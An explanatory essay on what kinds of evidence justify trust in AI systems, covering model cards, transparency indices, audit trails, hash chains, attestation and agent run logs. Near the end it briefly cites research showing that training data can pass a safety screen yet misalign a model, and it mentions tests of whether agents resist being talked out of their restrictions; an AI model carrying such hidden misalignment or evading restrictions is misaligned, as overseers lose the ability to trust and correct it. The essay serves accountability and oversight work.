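# Process evidence and product evidence for justified trust in AI systems

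## What trust, trustworthiness and evidence mean

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is justified when it rests on evidence that tracks how well the system behaves. Process evidence, such as a signed approval record, concerns how people developed, tested, approved and managed the system, and who those people were. Product evidence, such as a test score, concerns the system's parts, its outputs and its behaviour in tests and in use.

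Such evidence is needed because people's trust in a system may not match how well it behaves. They may avoid a system that works well or rely on one that will fail them, and opinion surveys measure only what they believe. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the American public and 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Checking whether the respondents are right requires information about the companies and their systems, which a larger survey would not provide.

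### Trust as an estimate

The political scientist Paul Bauer boiled a crowded field of definitions down to a truster A, a trustee B and a behaviour X that A prefers. For Bauer (2014), in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Trust and Trustworthiness*, the two concepts are both probabilities:

- Trustworthiness is the objective probability that B displays X.
- Trust is A's subjective estimate of that probability.

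Trust and trustworthiness both range from 0 to 1, and they can differ. Suppose a hospital's software flags urgent scans correctly 90 times in 100. A doctor who expects 99 correct overestimates the software and one who expects 60 underestimates it, but its performance is the same in both cases.

Bauer chose the word "preferred" rather than referring to a person's objective interest because we still feel betrayed when someone lies to us for our own good. He also allows dice, cars and planes as trustees, so the definition can apply to software. Some object that people do not calculate probabilities. Bauer replies that his definition does not depend on people being rational, so their estimates may be wrong or even systematically biased. A person who reports complete trust still runs a risk, because the estimate can be mistaken.

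In the book chapter *AI and Ethics*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, adopted this definition for AI systems. They stress that the truster makes the estimate now, about later behaviour. They also answer the objection that in practice people either trust a thing or do not, by setting a threshold on the scale. Bauer notes that nobody can measure trustworthiness until the trustee has acted, and that people can only predict it before then. They base that prediction on evidence.

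The definition does not specify which behaviour it concerns. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi and Miller (2020) specify it with a contract, a stated or implied commitment about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it, so the same system can be trustworthy on accuracy and untrustworthy on avoiding discrimination. Jacovi and Miller add that trust exists only where the truster sees a risk, so someone who asks a system a question they can already answer is not trusting it. By contrast, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score risks a default, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal.

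### Too much, too little, and for the wrong reasons

People can trust an AI system too much or too little. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government advisory body, calls these errors misplaced trust and unjustified mistrust. Misplaced trust exposes people to harm from bad systems, while unjustified mistrust keeps them from benefiting from good ones. Parasuraman and Riley introduced the terms "misuse" and "disuse" in 1997 for the corresponding failures in use, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) still uses them.

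CDEI calls trust justified when trust and trustworthiness are both present, and the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) still uses the term "justified trust". This standard is loose, because it counts a person's trust in a trustworthy system as justified even if they trust it because its screens look expensive.

Jacovi and Miller's notion of warranted trust is stricter and causal. Trust is warranted if a change in the system's trustworthiness would, at least in theory, change the trust. In their example, expensive screens and a good model often go together because a large budget pays for both, but a user who trusts the system because of its screens would go on trusting it if the predictions got worse. That trust is unwarranted, even if it never disappoints anyone. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction,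 allowing that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

The causal test also applies to evidence. A document, score or seal passes if it would look different were the system worse. A brochure fails this test, but results from trying the system on cases that resemble real use pass, provided the people running the trial report what they find. The same test applies to distrust. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets out all four combinations of trust and distrust, warranted and unwarranted, though it describes the scheme as an oversimplification. Evidence that leads a hospital to reject an unsafe product is as useful as evidence that leads it to buy a safe one.

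### Reliance

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people taking advice from AI, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts or rejects the advice. People may have to rely on a system they trust little, and they also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance either. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted human experts to give accurate information but often avoided asking them because they feared being judged. Heavy use of a product is therefore weak evidence that its users trust it, and even weaker evidence that they should.

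Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Researchers count both case by case, so a correct estimate of a system's overall accuracy is not enough to avoid them. A user who knows that a system is right 90% of the time still over-relies one time in ten if she accepts every answer. Jacovi and Miller describe a model that is no more accurate than a coin toss overall. A user then learns from an explanation that the model is more likely to be right on some kinds of case than on others. The model's accuracy is unchanged, but she can now anticipate when it will be right. Evidence about where a system fails can therefore help a user more than a more precise estimate of its overall accuracy.

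### Mechanisms and evidence

A trustworthiness mechanism, such as a filter, a privacy technique or a review step before release, makes a system behave better. Evidence gives people information about the result. It can help them make better decisions about a system, but even excellent documentation doesn't improve the system itself.

Some standards bodies make evidence part of the definition of trustworthiness. A working-group proposal in ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee on information technology of two international standards organisations, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love* (Alglave, 2026) quotes the American standards institute NIST as calling an entity trustworthy when sufficient evidence supports the claim. These definitions are appealing because a buyer can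 do little with a quality that nobody can check. But they imply that a good system stops being trustworthy if its records are destroyed. If we define trustworthiness separately from evidence, we can say instead that the system is as good as before but nobody can show it.

*Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) concludes that mechanisms make an AI system trustworthy, while evidence leads people to trust it. Both the mechanisms and the evidence can lie in the development process or in the product. The paper draws on interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, ten of whom worked mainly in computer science, and reports that practitioners often confuse trust with trustworthiness. One interviewee said that asking people whether they trust a system is not enough because "they need some evidence", some of which developers can build in.

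This is thin support for a general claim. All the interviewees worked for one research organisation and volunteered after an email or a colleague's suggestion. Most did research and focused on building models. The study did not interview users, so it shows only what developers think affects trust. Lu and colleagues believe that it generalises to most development teams, but they grant that the opinions may not represent the whole community. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021), which covers the same interviews, includes the same caveat. The support is also somewhat circular. The paper shares four authors with the *AI and Ethics* chapter and its conclusion repeats that chapter's distinction, so the interviews illustrate the distinction better than they test it.

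A few of the remarks even suggest that trust can depend on things other than evidence. One participant recalled a first meeting where stakeholders wanted to see the interface and some patients' risk profiles, and nobody asked how well the algorithm predicted. Another said it did not matter whether data providers' privacy worries were correct, because without trust there would be no collaboration. Evidence is one of several influences on trust, and measuring how strong it is requires experiments on users.

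### Which evidence, and for whom

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap between trust and trustworthiness to the truster's numeracy, prior beliefs and expectations, and to how much of the system's behaviour the truster can observe. They also cite earlier research in which a system's own characteristics played only a minor role in people's trust compared with factors such as regulation, familiarity with AI and worry about jobs. If that is right, much of the public's trust and distrust in AI is unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense.

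Their framework sets out mechanisms for each of the eight Australian principles, some in the product and some in the process and people around it. A selection:

| Principle | In the product | In the process |
|---|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Wellbeing metrics, lists of misuse cases | Stakeholder engagement, independent boards |
| Human-centred values | Explicit value definitions, value-aware training data | Procedures for weighing values against accuracy or profit |
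| Fairness | A stated definition of fairness, fairness-aware algorithms | Organisation-level boards, licensed developers |
| Privacy and security | Privacy-preserving designs such as federated learning | Procedures for defining privacy and settling trade-offs |
| Reliability and safety | Safety requirements and design patterns | Procedures for trade-offs with other qualities |
| Transparency and explainability | Features that generate explanations, provenance records | Access to code, data and models for stakeholders or their representatives |
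| Contestability | Features that let a person intervene before or after a decision | Conformance to standard processes |
| Accountability | Features that trace each decision to an accountable person | Life-cycle management of data and other materials |

No entry guarantees a good outcome by itself. Nobody can fully specify in advance what an autonomous system should and should not do, so Zhu and colleagues emphasize monitoring after release.

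Zhu and colleagues advise presenting evidence to suit the person who has to read it. An AI expert can assess an algorithm, but a member of the public has no use for one, and a system developer may understand both the algorithm and the data yet be poorly placed to judge bias. Whoever presents the evidence should consider the reader's technical ability, time and resources, and should let third parties examine it on the reader's behalf. Zhu and colleagues would focus on the product for principles that can be defined, measured and technically assured, as privacy often can, and on the process for other principles. Respect for human values, for example, has no agreed metric, so assessing it depends more on a record of whom the team consulted and how it settled conflicts.

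But process then matters most where nobody can measure what it achieved. Papakonstantinou and colleagues raise a version of this objection. They argue that outsiders cannot tell a company that invests in responsible development from one that merely claims to, and that a company can scale back its internal governance with little of this visible to outsiders. They write for a council that advocates certification, which gives them an interest in the diagnosis, but the point holds for any process whose records stay inside the firm. Third-party access partly answers this objection. Another weakness is that Zhu and colleagues write of presenting "assurance mechanisms" to stakeholders as if a mechanism were its own evidence, although their own worked case shows that it is not.

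### The crop-yield project

The project aimed to improve a model that predicts crop yields. An earlier version was already part of a commercial software product. The new model was trained on commercial satellite data and on data collected on farms, most of which belonged to individual farmers. Some farmers contributed data, and farmers would also use the predictions.

Data ownership was a problem and the data differed statistically from farm to farm, so the team chose federated learning. Each farm's data stay on a local server, where a model trains on them. Only encrypted model updates leave the server, and software combines them into a shared global model.

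Federated learning met the team's requirements for data privacy, but it worked poorly as evidence because the team found the technique, its privacy guarantees and its security measures difficult to explain to farmers. The team attributed the farmers' adequate trust to their general trust in the project team and to two simple ideas, that the data never left the local server and that the encryption was strong. The farmers had very little trust in any third party that might use the data.

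The farmers' trust may have been well placed, but it falls short on Jacovi and Miller's test because it did not track the privacy mechanism. If a programming error had weakened the protection, their confidence in the team would probably have stayed the same until something leaked. Still, their trust was not foolish. Jacovi and Miller count expert opinion as one way for non-experts to reach warranted trust, though whether to believe the expert is a question of trust between people. The simple notions also had limits. A farmer could withdraw and have the data deleted, but the model already trained on those data did not change at once, and "the data never left the server" does not cover that.

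Other measures reached the farmers to varying degrees. The team shared its code, data and models with stakeholders as far as confidentiality allowed, but the farmers could not evaluate them directly. Two team members built fairness-aware models in parallel to check the process. The team did not explicitly explain its fairness work to the farmers, but it trained and explained the model using attributes they understood, to give them grounds to trust that it was fair across groups. "Adequate trust" is the team's own judgement. Zhu and colleagues applied their framework to the project only in retrospect, and they report no measurement of what the farmers believed.

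### One item, two roles

Mechanism and evidence are roles, and a single item can play both. Monitoring is the standard example. If software detects that a model's accuracy is slipping and engineers retrain it, monitoring has made the system behave better. The same readings are evidence when shown to a regulator. One CSIRO interviewee wanted measurements that would prove compliance and also warn when a value was approaching its threshold. Another wanted version control and a tamper-proof log, and Lu and colleagues credit such records with improving both trust and trustworthiness. An item can also play only one role. Readings that nobody acts on can be evidence but don't improve the system, while an automatic correction can improve the system without giving outsiders any evidence if they never hear of it.

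Lu and colleagues' catalogue of design patterns shows how awkward it is to give each item a single role. They label every pattern either "trust" or "trustworthiness". They place continuous validation of a running system under trustworthiness, and a recorder for auditors and credentials for AI components under trust. But they also place a switch that lets an operator override the system or shut it down under trust, although the first benefit they list for it is increased safety.

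### Which process, and how much of the system

Process evidence is about how a system was developed and managed, such as who collected the data, which tests the team ran and who approved the release. In this literature, "process" can also mean the reasoning that leads to a particular answer. It has this meaning in Jacovi and Miller's account, which separates intrinsic trust, which comes from seeing that a model's reasoning matches what the user expects of good reasoning, from extrinsic trust, which comes from tests and track record. They compare a doctor who cites respectable studies with a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. A model's written reasoning for one answer is part of its output, so it belongs with product evidence.

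Either kind of evidence can cover the model alone or the whole deployed system. System-level evidence covers the model, its instructions, its tools, its filters and the people who review its work. Lu and colleagues observe that joining AI components to ordinary software creates new behaviour, so the ethics of the whole system need to be considered. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that current evaluation almost always targets the model, and so leaves out who uses it, for what purpose and under what oversight.

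Alglave, a computer scientist, gives the example of an AI agent that renews her grandmother's passport. A language model proposes each step, while other components fetch the photograph rules, keep her place if she is interrupted, fill in the form and submit it. A perfect test score for the language model wouldn't show that the application reached the passport office and nobody else. Alglave thinks such systems, if well designed, may be more trustworthy than a lone model, because designers can restrict what the system sees and run checks before it acts at the points where components connect.

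## Documentation and audit trails of how a system was built

Outsiders usually learn how a developer built an AI system from documents that the developer wrote. Three of the standard formats date from 2018: the datasheet for a dataset, the model card for a trained model and the FactSheet for a complete service. Developers of the most advanced models now also publish system cards. These documents mix process and product evidence, since one document may describe how a team collected its data and report how the finished model scored. An audit trail records much of the same information, but software and staff write it entry by entry during the work.

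### Documents that developers write

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows an idea from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what uses suit it, and how they will distribute and maintain it. Some questions are quite detailed, such as how much crowdworkers earned and whether people who consented to the use of their data can later withdraw consent.

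A dataset's creators answer the datasheet's questions by hand at each stage of the work. Gebru and colleagues reject automation because they want creators to reflect, and to change what they are doing while they still can. A datasheet is therefore partly a way to make the dataset more trustworthy. Gebru and colleagues claim little for it as evidence, and do not intend it to prove what a dataset contains or to track versions.

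A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave it nine sections: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations, and caveats. They want developers to break results down by group and by combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. They illustrate this with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The women the company hired as secretaries were all White, and the Black people it hired for its factories were all men. The judges reasoned that it could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people.

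"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a smile detector, which lists error rates by age and gender on photographs of celebrities. The card also includes a warning that the test does not cover race or skin type, which other researchers had linked to unequal error rates. A buyer can use that warning to decide what else to test.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposes documenting a whole AI service, because a service can be unsafe even when each of its components is safe. A speech translation service, for example, may combine separate models for recognising speech, translating text and producing a voice. A FactSheet describes the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origins, the scenarios its supplier tested, and how it may respond to untested ones. Arnold and colleagues, who worked at IBM, modelled it on the supplier's declaration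 of conformity, in which a company states that its own product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. They recognise that a supplier may choose test conditions that make the service look better, so they propose standardising the metrics and conditions precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests.

System cards are closer to safety reports. OpenAI wrote one for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI tested whether the agent follows usage policies, resists attempts to talk it out of its restrictions, invents facts or treats groups unfairly. OpenAI also tested for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

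Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that staff often compile such documents by hand from internal notes and dashboards. Readers see a summary and rarely the underlying records.

### How much developers disclose

The most detailed measurement concerns foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing that went into a company's flagship model, the model itself, and its use after release. Seven companies submitted reports. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information with the help of an AI search agent. Two people independently scored each of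 the 1,300 items, agreed on 89.4%, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could contest their scores.

The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, and without it the average would be about 36. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The companies were much readier to disclose some things than others:

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
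| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safety measures work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating its capability tests | 2 |
| Computing used in the final training run | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the capability tests | 0 |

The last row gives reason to doubt the first, because a model that was trained on the test questions may score well from memory, and no company published enough for a reader to rule this out. Wan and colleagues attribute the pattern to incentives, since capability results help sell a model while risk results can expose a company to lawsuits. Model cards have not solved the lack of disclosure. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information such as a model's size and architecture, although many of them publish a model card or a technical report.

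The average score had been 58 in 2024, but changes in the method may explain much of the fall. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged. Half as many companies wrote their own reports as in 2024, and companies that do so tend to score higher. *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, a summary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, mentions the new criteria before reporting that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence that transparency declined. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

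The score measures how much a company discloses, and partly how much effort it puts into disclosure. Scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies saw their initial results and replied. IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its model behaves better than OpenAI's, or that everything IBM disclosed is accurate.

Developers disclose even less about AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of 30 prominent agents, using public material and correspondence with developers. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

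A field may be blank because the developer ran a test but kept the results private. Developers of only four agents sent substantive comments on their entries, so errors may remain. Staufer and colleagues also recorded only information about the agent, not documentation of the underlying model. This is fair, because a model card doesn't cover the agent's tools, memory and planning.

Other kinds of openness don't supply this documentation either. Many developers release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable releases of this kind, and none includes the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, which shows that full disclosure is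 possible.

### A snapshot that its author selects

Even a complete card describes a single version at a single time. Mitchell and colleagues show this with a card for two versions of a tool that detects toxic comments. The first version performed poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better after its developers worked on the problem. Someone who judged the fifth version by the first version's results would reject a tool that had improved. Trusting a favourable card after the system has changed is more dangerous, and a company can change a system's instructions or filters the day after it publishes the card.

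A model card's author also decides what to include. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubt that standards will soon be tight enough to prevent misleading cards. An author can mislead without writing anything false, by choosing an easy test set or leaving out a weak result. A card therefore passes Jacovi and Miller's causal test only if its author reports bad results as readily as good ones. Figures that readers can reproduce are more reliable, because outsiders can catch false ones. Only two of the 13 companies in the transparency index made their capability test results reproducible.

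Cards also tend to leave out decisions. A reader may learn how a model scored but not who approved its release, what that person knew at the time, or which checks somebody agreed to skip.

### What goes into an audit trail

An audit trail is meant to preserve those decisions alongside the technical history. Brundage and colleagues had recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) that standards bodies develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. Ojewale and colleagues, at Brown University, work out what a trail for a system built on a large language model should contain:

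| Stage | Technical records | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Training the base model | Data sources and licences, filtering steps, training settings | Permission to start training, exceptions for particular data, terms of release |
| Choosing a base model | Model name and version, supplier, licence limits | Who owns the project, which uses they intend and exclude |
| Adapting and testing it | Version of the fine-tuning data, prompts, test results and their scope | Who authorised release, for what purpose and on what conditions |
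| Deployment | Live version, settings, filters, connected tools | Who decided to go live, who may change the system or withdraw it |
| Operation | Usage, alerts, signs that performance is drifting | Who handled an incident, what evidence they consulted and what they did |

Small pieces of software called emitters capture the technical records. A developer attaches them to tools the team already uses. For example, a training program with an emitter writes an entry when it starts, when it saves a copy of the model and when it finishes. Each entry has a timestamp and fixed identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an auditor can connect a training run in March to a complaint in October.

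People enter the decisions themselves, using a form that classifies each one as an approval, a risk waiver or an attestation. An approval might authorise a dataset or a release. A risk waiver records that someone set aside a standard control, usually for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement by a responsible person, for example that the team holds a licence for its data. Each entry names the person responsible, gives the reasons and any conditions, and cites supporting documents such as a risk assessment. Waivers are especially useful to an investigator because a model card has no obvious place for them.

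All these entries go into a single append-only log, where software adds new entries at the end and never edits old ones. To correct a mistake, someone adds another entry and leaves the original in place.

An auditor works from the same log. She first checks that nobody has altered it, by a method explained below. She can then list every entry for a deployment in date order, or compare two releases to see which prompts, filters and settings changed. Software can check some rules automatically. For example, if an industry requires approval before every high-risk deployment, software can search for deployments that lack it. The auditor can export the relevant entries for a regulator, and the system can log that export too, to keep a record of who looked at what.

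Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source version of part of the design in Python to show that the design is feasible. They have not tried it in a working organisation, and they leave open whether auditors would use such a trail well or whether keeping one would change how developers behave. They also expect practical problems, because a busy system can generate millions of entries and a log that names everyone who touched a model could be used to monitor staff.

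### The mortgage assistant

Ojewale and colleagues use a hypothetical bank to illustrate the audit trail. The bank buys access to a language model, fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts and mortgage policies, connects it to its product catalogue and offers it to some customers as BankGPT. Loan officers still make the lending decisions. Months later, a customer follows BankGPT's guidance, but the bank's underwriters tell the customer that the recommended mortgage doesn't suit their income and risk profile. The customer complains, and a loan officer passes on the complaint.

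Without a trail, the bank's investigators would have to piece the history together from experiment records, configuration files and old emails. With one, they can look up most of the basic facts:

| Question | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Which version was the customer using? | Deployment entries for that channel and date |
| Was the customer in a group that was meant to have access? | Entries for each stage of the rollout |
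| Which instructions, settings and product information were active? | Entries for configuration changes |
| What data did the team use, and how did the model score before release? | Fine-tuning and evaluation entries |
| Who authorised the release, and did anyone waive a check? | Approval and waiver entries |
| Why did the assistant recommend that mortgage? | Not in the trail |

The last question still requires interviews and analysis of what the assistant and the customer wrote, which belongs in a run log. Ojewale and colleagues state that a trail records the order of events but doesn't establish that one caused another. If a configuration change came two days before the bad advice, investigators would have good reason to suspect it, and they could test it by asking the assistant the customer's question under both the old and the new settings. The trail makes that test possible because it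 identifies the settings to restore.

The trail can also clear people. If it shows that the bank followed all its own rules, the rules were inadequate or the model failed in a way that the tests missed. The bank would have good reason to change its tests and little reason to discipline the engineer who deployed the model.

But the bank's own trail begins when it buys the base model. The supplier holds the records of what happened earlier and may refuse to share them. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a supplier could publish a signed reference to an entry in its log, along with a few non-sensitive facts such as the model's version and a digital fingerprint of its file. The bank could then confirm that it received the model the supplier describes. It still would not learn what data the supplier used unless the supplier disclosed it, and the transparency index suggests that most suppliers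 would not.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

A bank that expects a lawsuit has a motive to rewrite its log. Ojewale and colleagues' software makes rewriting detectable by using SHA-256, a standard hash function, which turns any file or text into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing the input even slightly gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

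In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is entry number i, h_i is its hash and H is the hash function. The first entry has no predecessor, so the chain starts from a fixed value, h_0.

Suppose the bank's log has five entries. Entry 1 registers the fine-tuning data, entry 2 marks the end of fine-tuning, entry 3 shows that 6% of the assistant's test answers were unsuitable, entry 4 records the approval of the release, and entry 5 records the deployment. After the complaint, an employee changes the 6% in entry 3 to 2%.

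If she changes nothing else, the auditor catches her at once. He calculates H(h_2, e_3) from the altered entry, and the result does not match the h_3 stored in the log. If she replaces h_3 as well, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because the stored h_4 depends on the old h_3. But she can go on and recalculate everything that follows. With an asterisk for each value she has changed, the two logs look like this:

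| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash in the rewritten log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data registered | h_1 | h_1 |
| 2. Fine-tuning ends | h_2 | h_2 |
| 3. Test result | h_3 = H(h_2, e_3) | h_3* = H(h_2, e_3*) |
| 4. Release approved | h_4 = H(h_3, e_4) | h_4* = H(h_3*, e_4) |
| 5. Deployment | h_5 = H(h_4, e_5) | h_5* = H(h_4*, e_5) |

An auditor who checks every link in the rewritten log will find it consistent, and a computer can produce it in well under a second. Deleting the end of the log is even easier, because entries 1 to 4 form a valid chain by themselves.

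If the bank holds the only copy of the log, checking the chain is not enough to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated it, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it is. The auditor also needs a hash that the bank cannot change. If the bank gave h_5 to an outsider on the day of deployment, the auditor can compare it with the last hash in the log he receives, and h_5* will not match. h_5 is a short string that protects all five entries without revealing them to the outsider. Ojewale and colleagues mention such outside anchoring as a way to strengthen a log, but an auditor who distrusts the bank needs it.

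*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) lists several possible outsiders, including timestamping services, public transparency logs and blockchains. The bank can still rewrite anything it has added since it last lodged a hash. Lodging a hash after every entry prevents this but costs more and reveals how often the bank makes changes.

### Signatures and attestation

A hash chain doesn't identify who wrote an entry, but a digital signature can help. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code for a particular entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code. If the bank's risk committee signs its approvals with a key that engineers can't reach, an engineer who rewrites the log cannot forge the committee's approval of the new version. Signatures don't protect against cheating by the bank as a whole, since it controls all the keys.

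Signatures can also identify a running system. ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. Staufer and colleagues found no other agent that did this among the 30 they studied. The signature shows where a request came from, but not whether the user wanted the agent to send it.

Hardware attestation moves the secret key into a chip, where the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to reach it. It works as follows:

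1. The person checking the machine sends it a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
2. The chip, which has recorded hashes of the software that the machine loaded, signs those hashes together with the random number.
3. The checker confirms with the manufacturer's public key that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. The checker compares the hashes with those of the software that ought to be running.

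If the software also hashes the model file when it loads, the chip's signature can cover the model too, and a customer can confirm that a supplier is running the version it promised. Apple uses the same idea in Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its devices. It publishes hashes of the server software in an append-only log, and a customer's device sends data only to servers that prove they are running software recorded in the log.

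Proving which data produced a model is harder, because nobody can simply read the training data off the finished weights. A developer could train the model on attested hardware that signs the hashes of the data, the training code and the resulting model together. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed another method in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training run, including the data and copies of the model saved during training, and the verifier tests whether that run could have produced the final model. With either method, somebody still has to examine the data to judge their quality. Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer, and a flaw in the chip could let its owner fake the result.

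### What a verified record leaves open

An intact log can still mislead. Brömme's working paper, dated September 2026, sets out what each kind of record can support and what it cannot. It is a conceptual paper by an independent researcher and reports no tests of a real system, but most of its points follow from how the techniques work. They include:

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
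|---|---|---|
| Hash | The entry is the one that somebody originally hashed | That the entry is true |
| Hash lodged with an outsider | The entry existed by a certain time | When the event itself took place |
| Signature | Someone used a particular key to sign | That the signer was honest or had authority |
| Recorded approval | Someone recorded a decision under a stated policy | That the approver understood the consequences |
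| Entry from logging software | An event passed through the logger | That every relevant event did |
| Record of a safety measure | Someone documented the measure as in place | That the measure works |

In the bank's case, if the engineer had typed 2% into entry 3 on the first day, every hash would match and the outsider's copy would contain the same false figure. The chain would still prevent her from quietly correcting the figure once the complaint arrived. Someone would have to check the test answers or rerun the test to find out whether the figure was ever right.

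A signature can show that a manager's key signed the release, but not that the manager was entitled to approve it. The auditor has to check that against a separate list of who could approve what on that date. Someone may also have signed with a stolen key, or the manager may have signed a batch of approvals without reading them.

Omissions are the hardest to detect, because an event that nobody recorded leaves no broken link. Brömme suggests comparing the log with an independent list of the entries it ought to contain:

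C = M / N_expected

N_expected is the number of entries that the rules require, and M is the number of those for which the auditor finds a valid record. If the bank's policy required 40 approvals last year and the log contains 38 of them, C is 0.95 and two approvals are missing. The list of required approvals has to come from a source other than the log, because if the bank counted only the approvals it had recorded, it would find 38 out of 38 and report full coverage. Even a correct score of 1 covers only the events that the rules require to be recorded, so it would not reveal that a director had overruled the risk committee by telephone if no rule required a record of that.

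Brömme wants the people and software that keep the records to be separate from those whose work the records describe, with their own keys and reporting line to management. Companies may also use AI to review the logs, and Brömme treats the AI's findings as claims that need checking, because a faulty reviewer can produce a report that is well-formed, signed and anchored but wrong. Brömme recommends that people regularly compare a sample of the findings with the original records, but admits that this may only shift the problem to whoever does the checking.

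A safety measure can fail even when the records of it are accurate and complete. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, so an accurate record of the screening does not show that the screen works.

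## Logs of what a running system did

The bank's investigators could learn from an audit trail which version of BankGPT advised the customer, who approved that version and which settings were live. They would need a run log to find out what the assistant read and wrote in that conversation. A run log records what a deployed system received, did and produced on a particular occasion. It is product evidence, usually about the whole system.

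Run logs matter most for agents, because agents take actions and can reach a correct result through faulty steps. An agent may refund the right amount after reading the wrong policy, and then get the next case wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, points out that a correct final answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the agent's tool calls were justified.

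### A refund, entry by entry

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. On 20 March a customer writes that a €120 kettle leaks, and attaches a photograph. The shop's software logs the following:

| Time | Kind of entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Request | Customer's message about order 4471, with one photograph |
| 10:02:11 | Configuration | Model version, version 14 of the shop's instructions, available tools, €100 limit on refunds without approval |
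| 10:02:14 | Tool call | Order lookup for 4471. Result: kettle, €120, delivered 3 March |
| 10:02:17 | Retrieved source | Refund policy, version 7, section 4: refunds for faulty goods within 60 days of delivery |
| 10:02:21 | Model output | Proposal to refund €120 because the photograph shows a fault |
| 10:02:22 | Check | Amount is above €100, so the software sends the proposal to a person |
| 10:09:40 | Human approval | Account "m.ruiz" selects "approve" |
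| 10:09:41 | Tool call | Request to the payment company: order 4471, €120, original card. Result: accepted |
| 10:09:43 | Final message | "I checked your photo and have refunded €120." |

Some claims follow directly from these entries. The agent asked the payment company to return €120 to the original card, and the company accepted the request. The model's input included section 4 of version 7 of the refund policy. The spending limit worked on this occasion, since the refund waited until someone used Ruiz's account to approve it. The configuration entry connects the run to the audit trail, where an investigator can look up who authorised version 14 of the instructions.

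Other claims need more evidence than the log contains. "Accepted" does not mean the money arrived, which only the payment company's or the customer's bank's records can confirm. The approval entry doesn't show that Ruiz looked at the photograph, or even that Ruiz was the person at the keyboard. The policy passage came before the proposal, but the model might have proposed the same refund without it. The log also doesn't show whether the kettle leaks.

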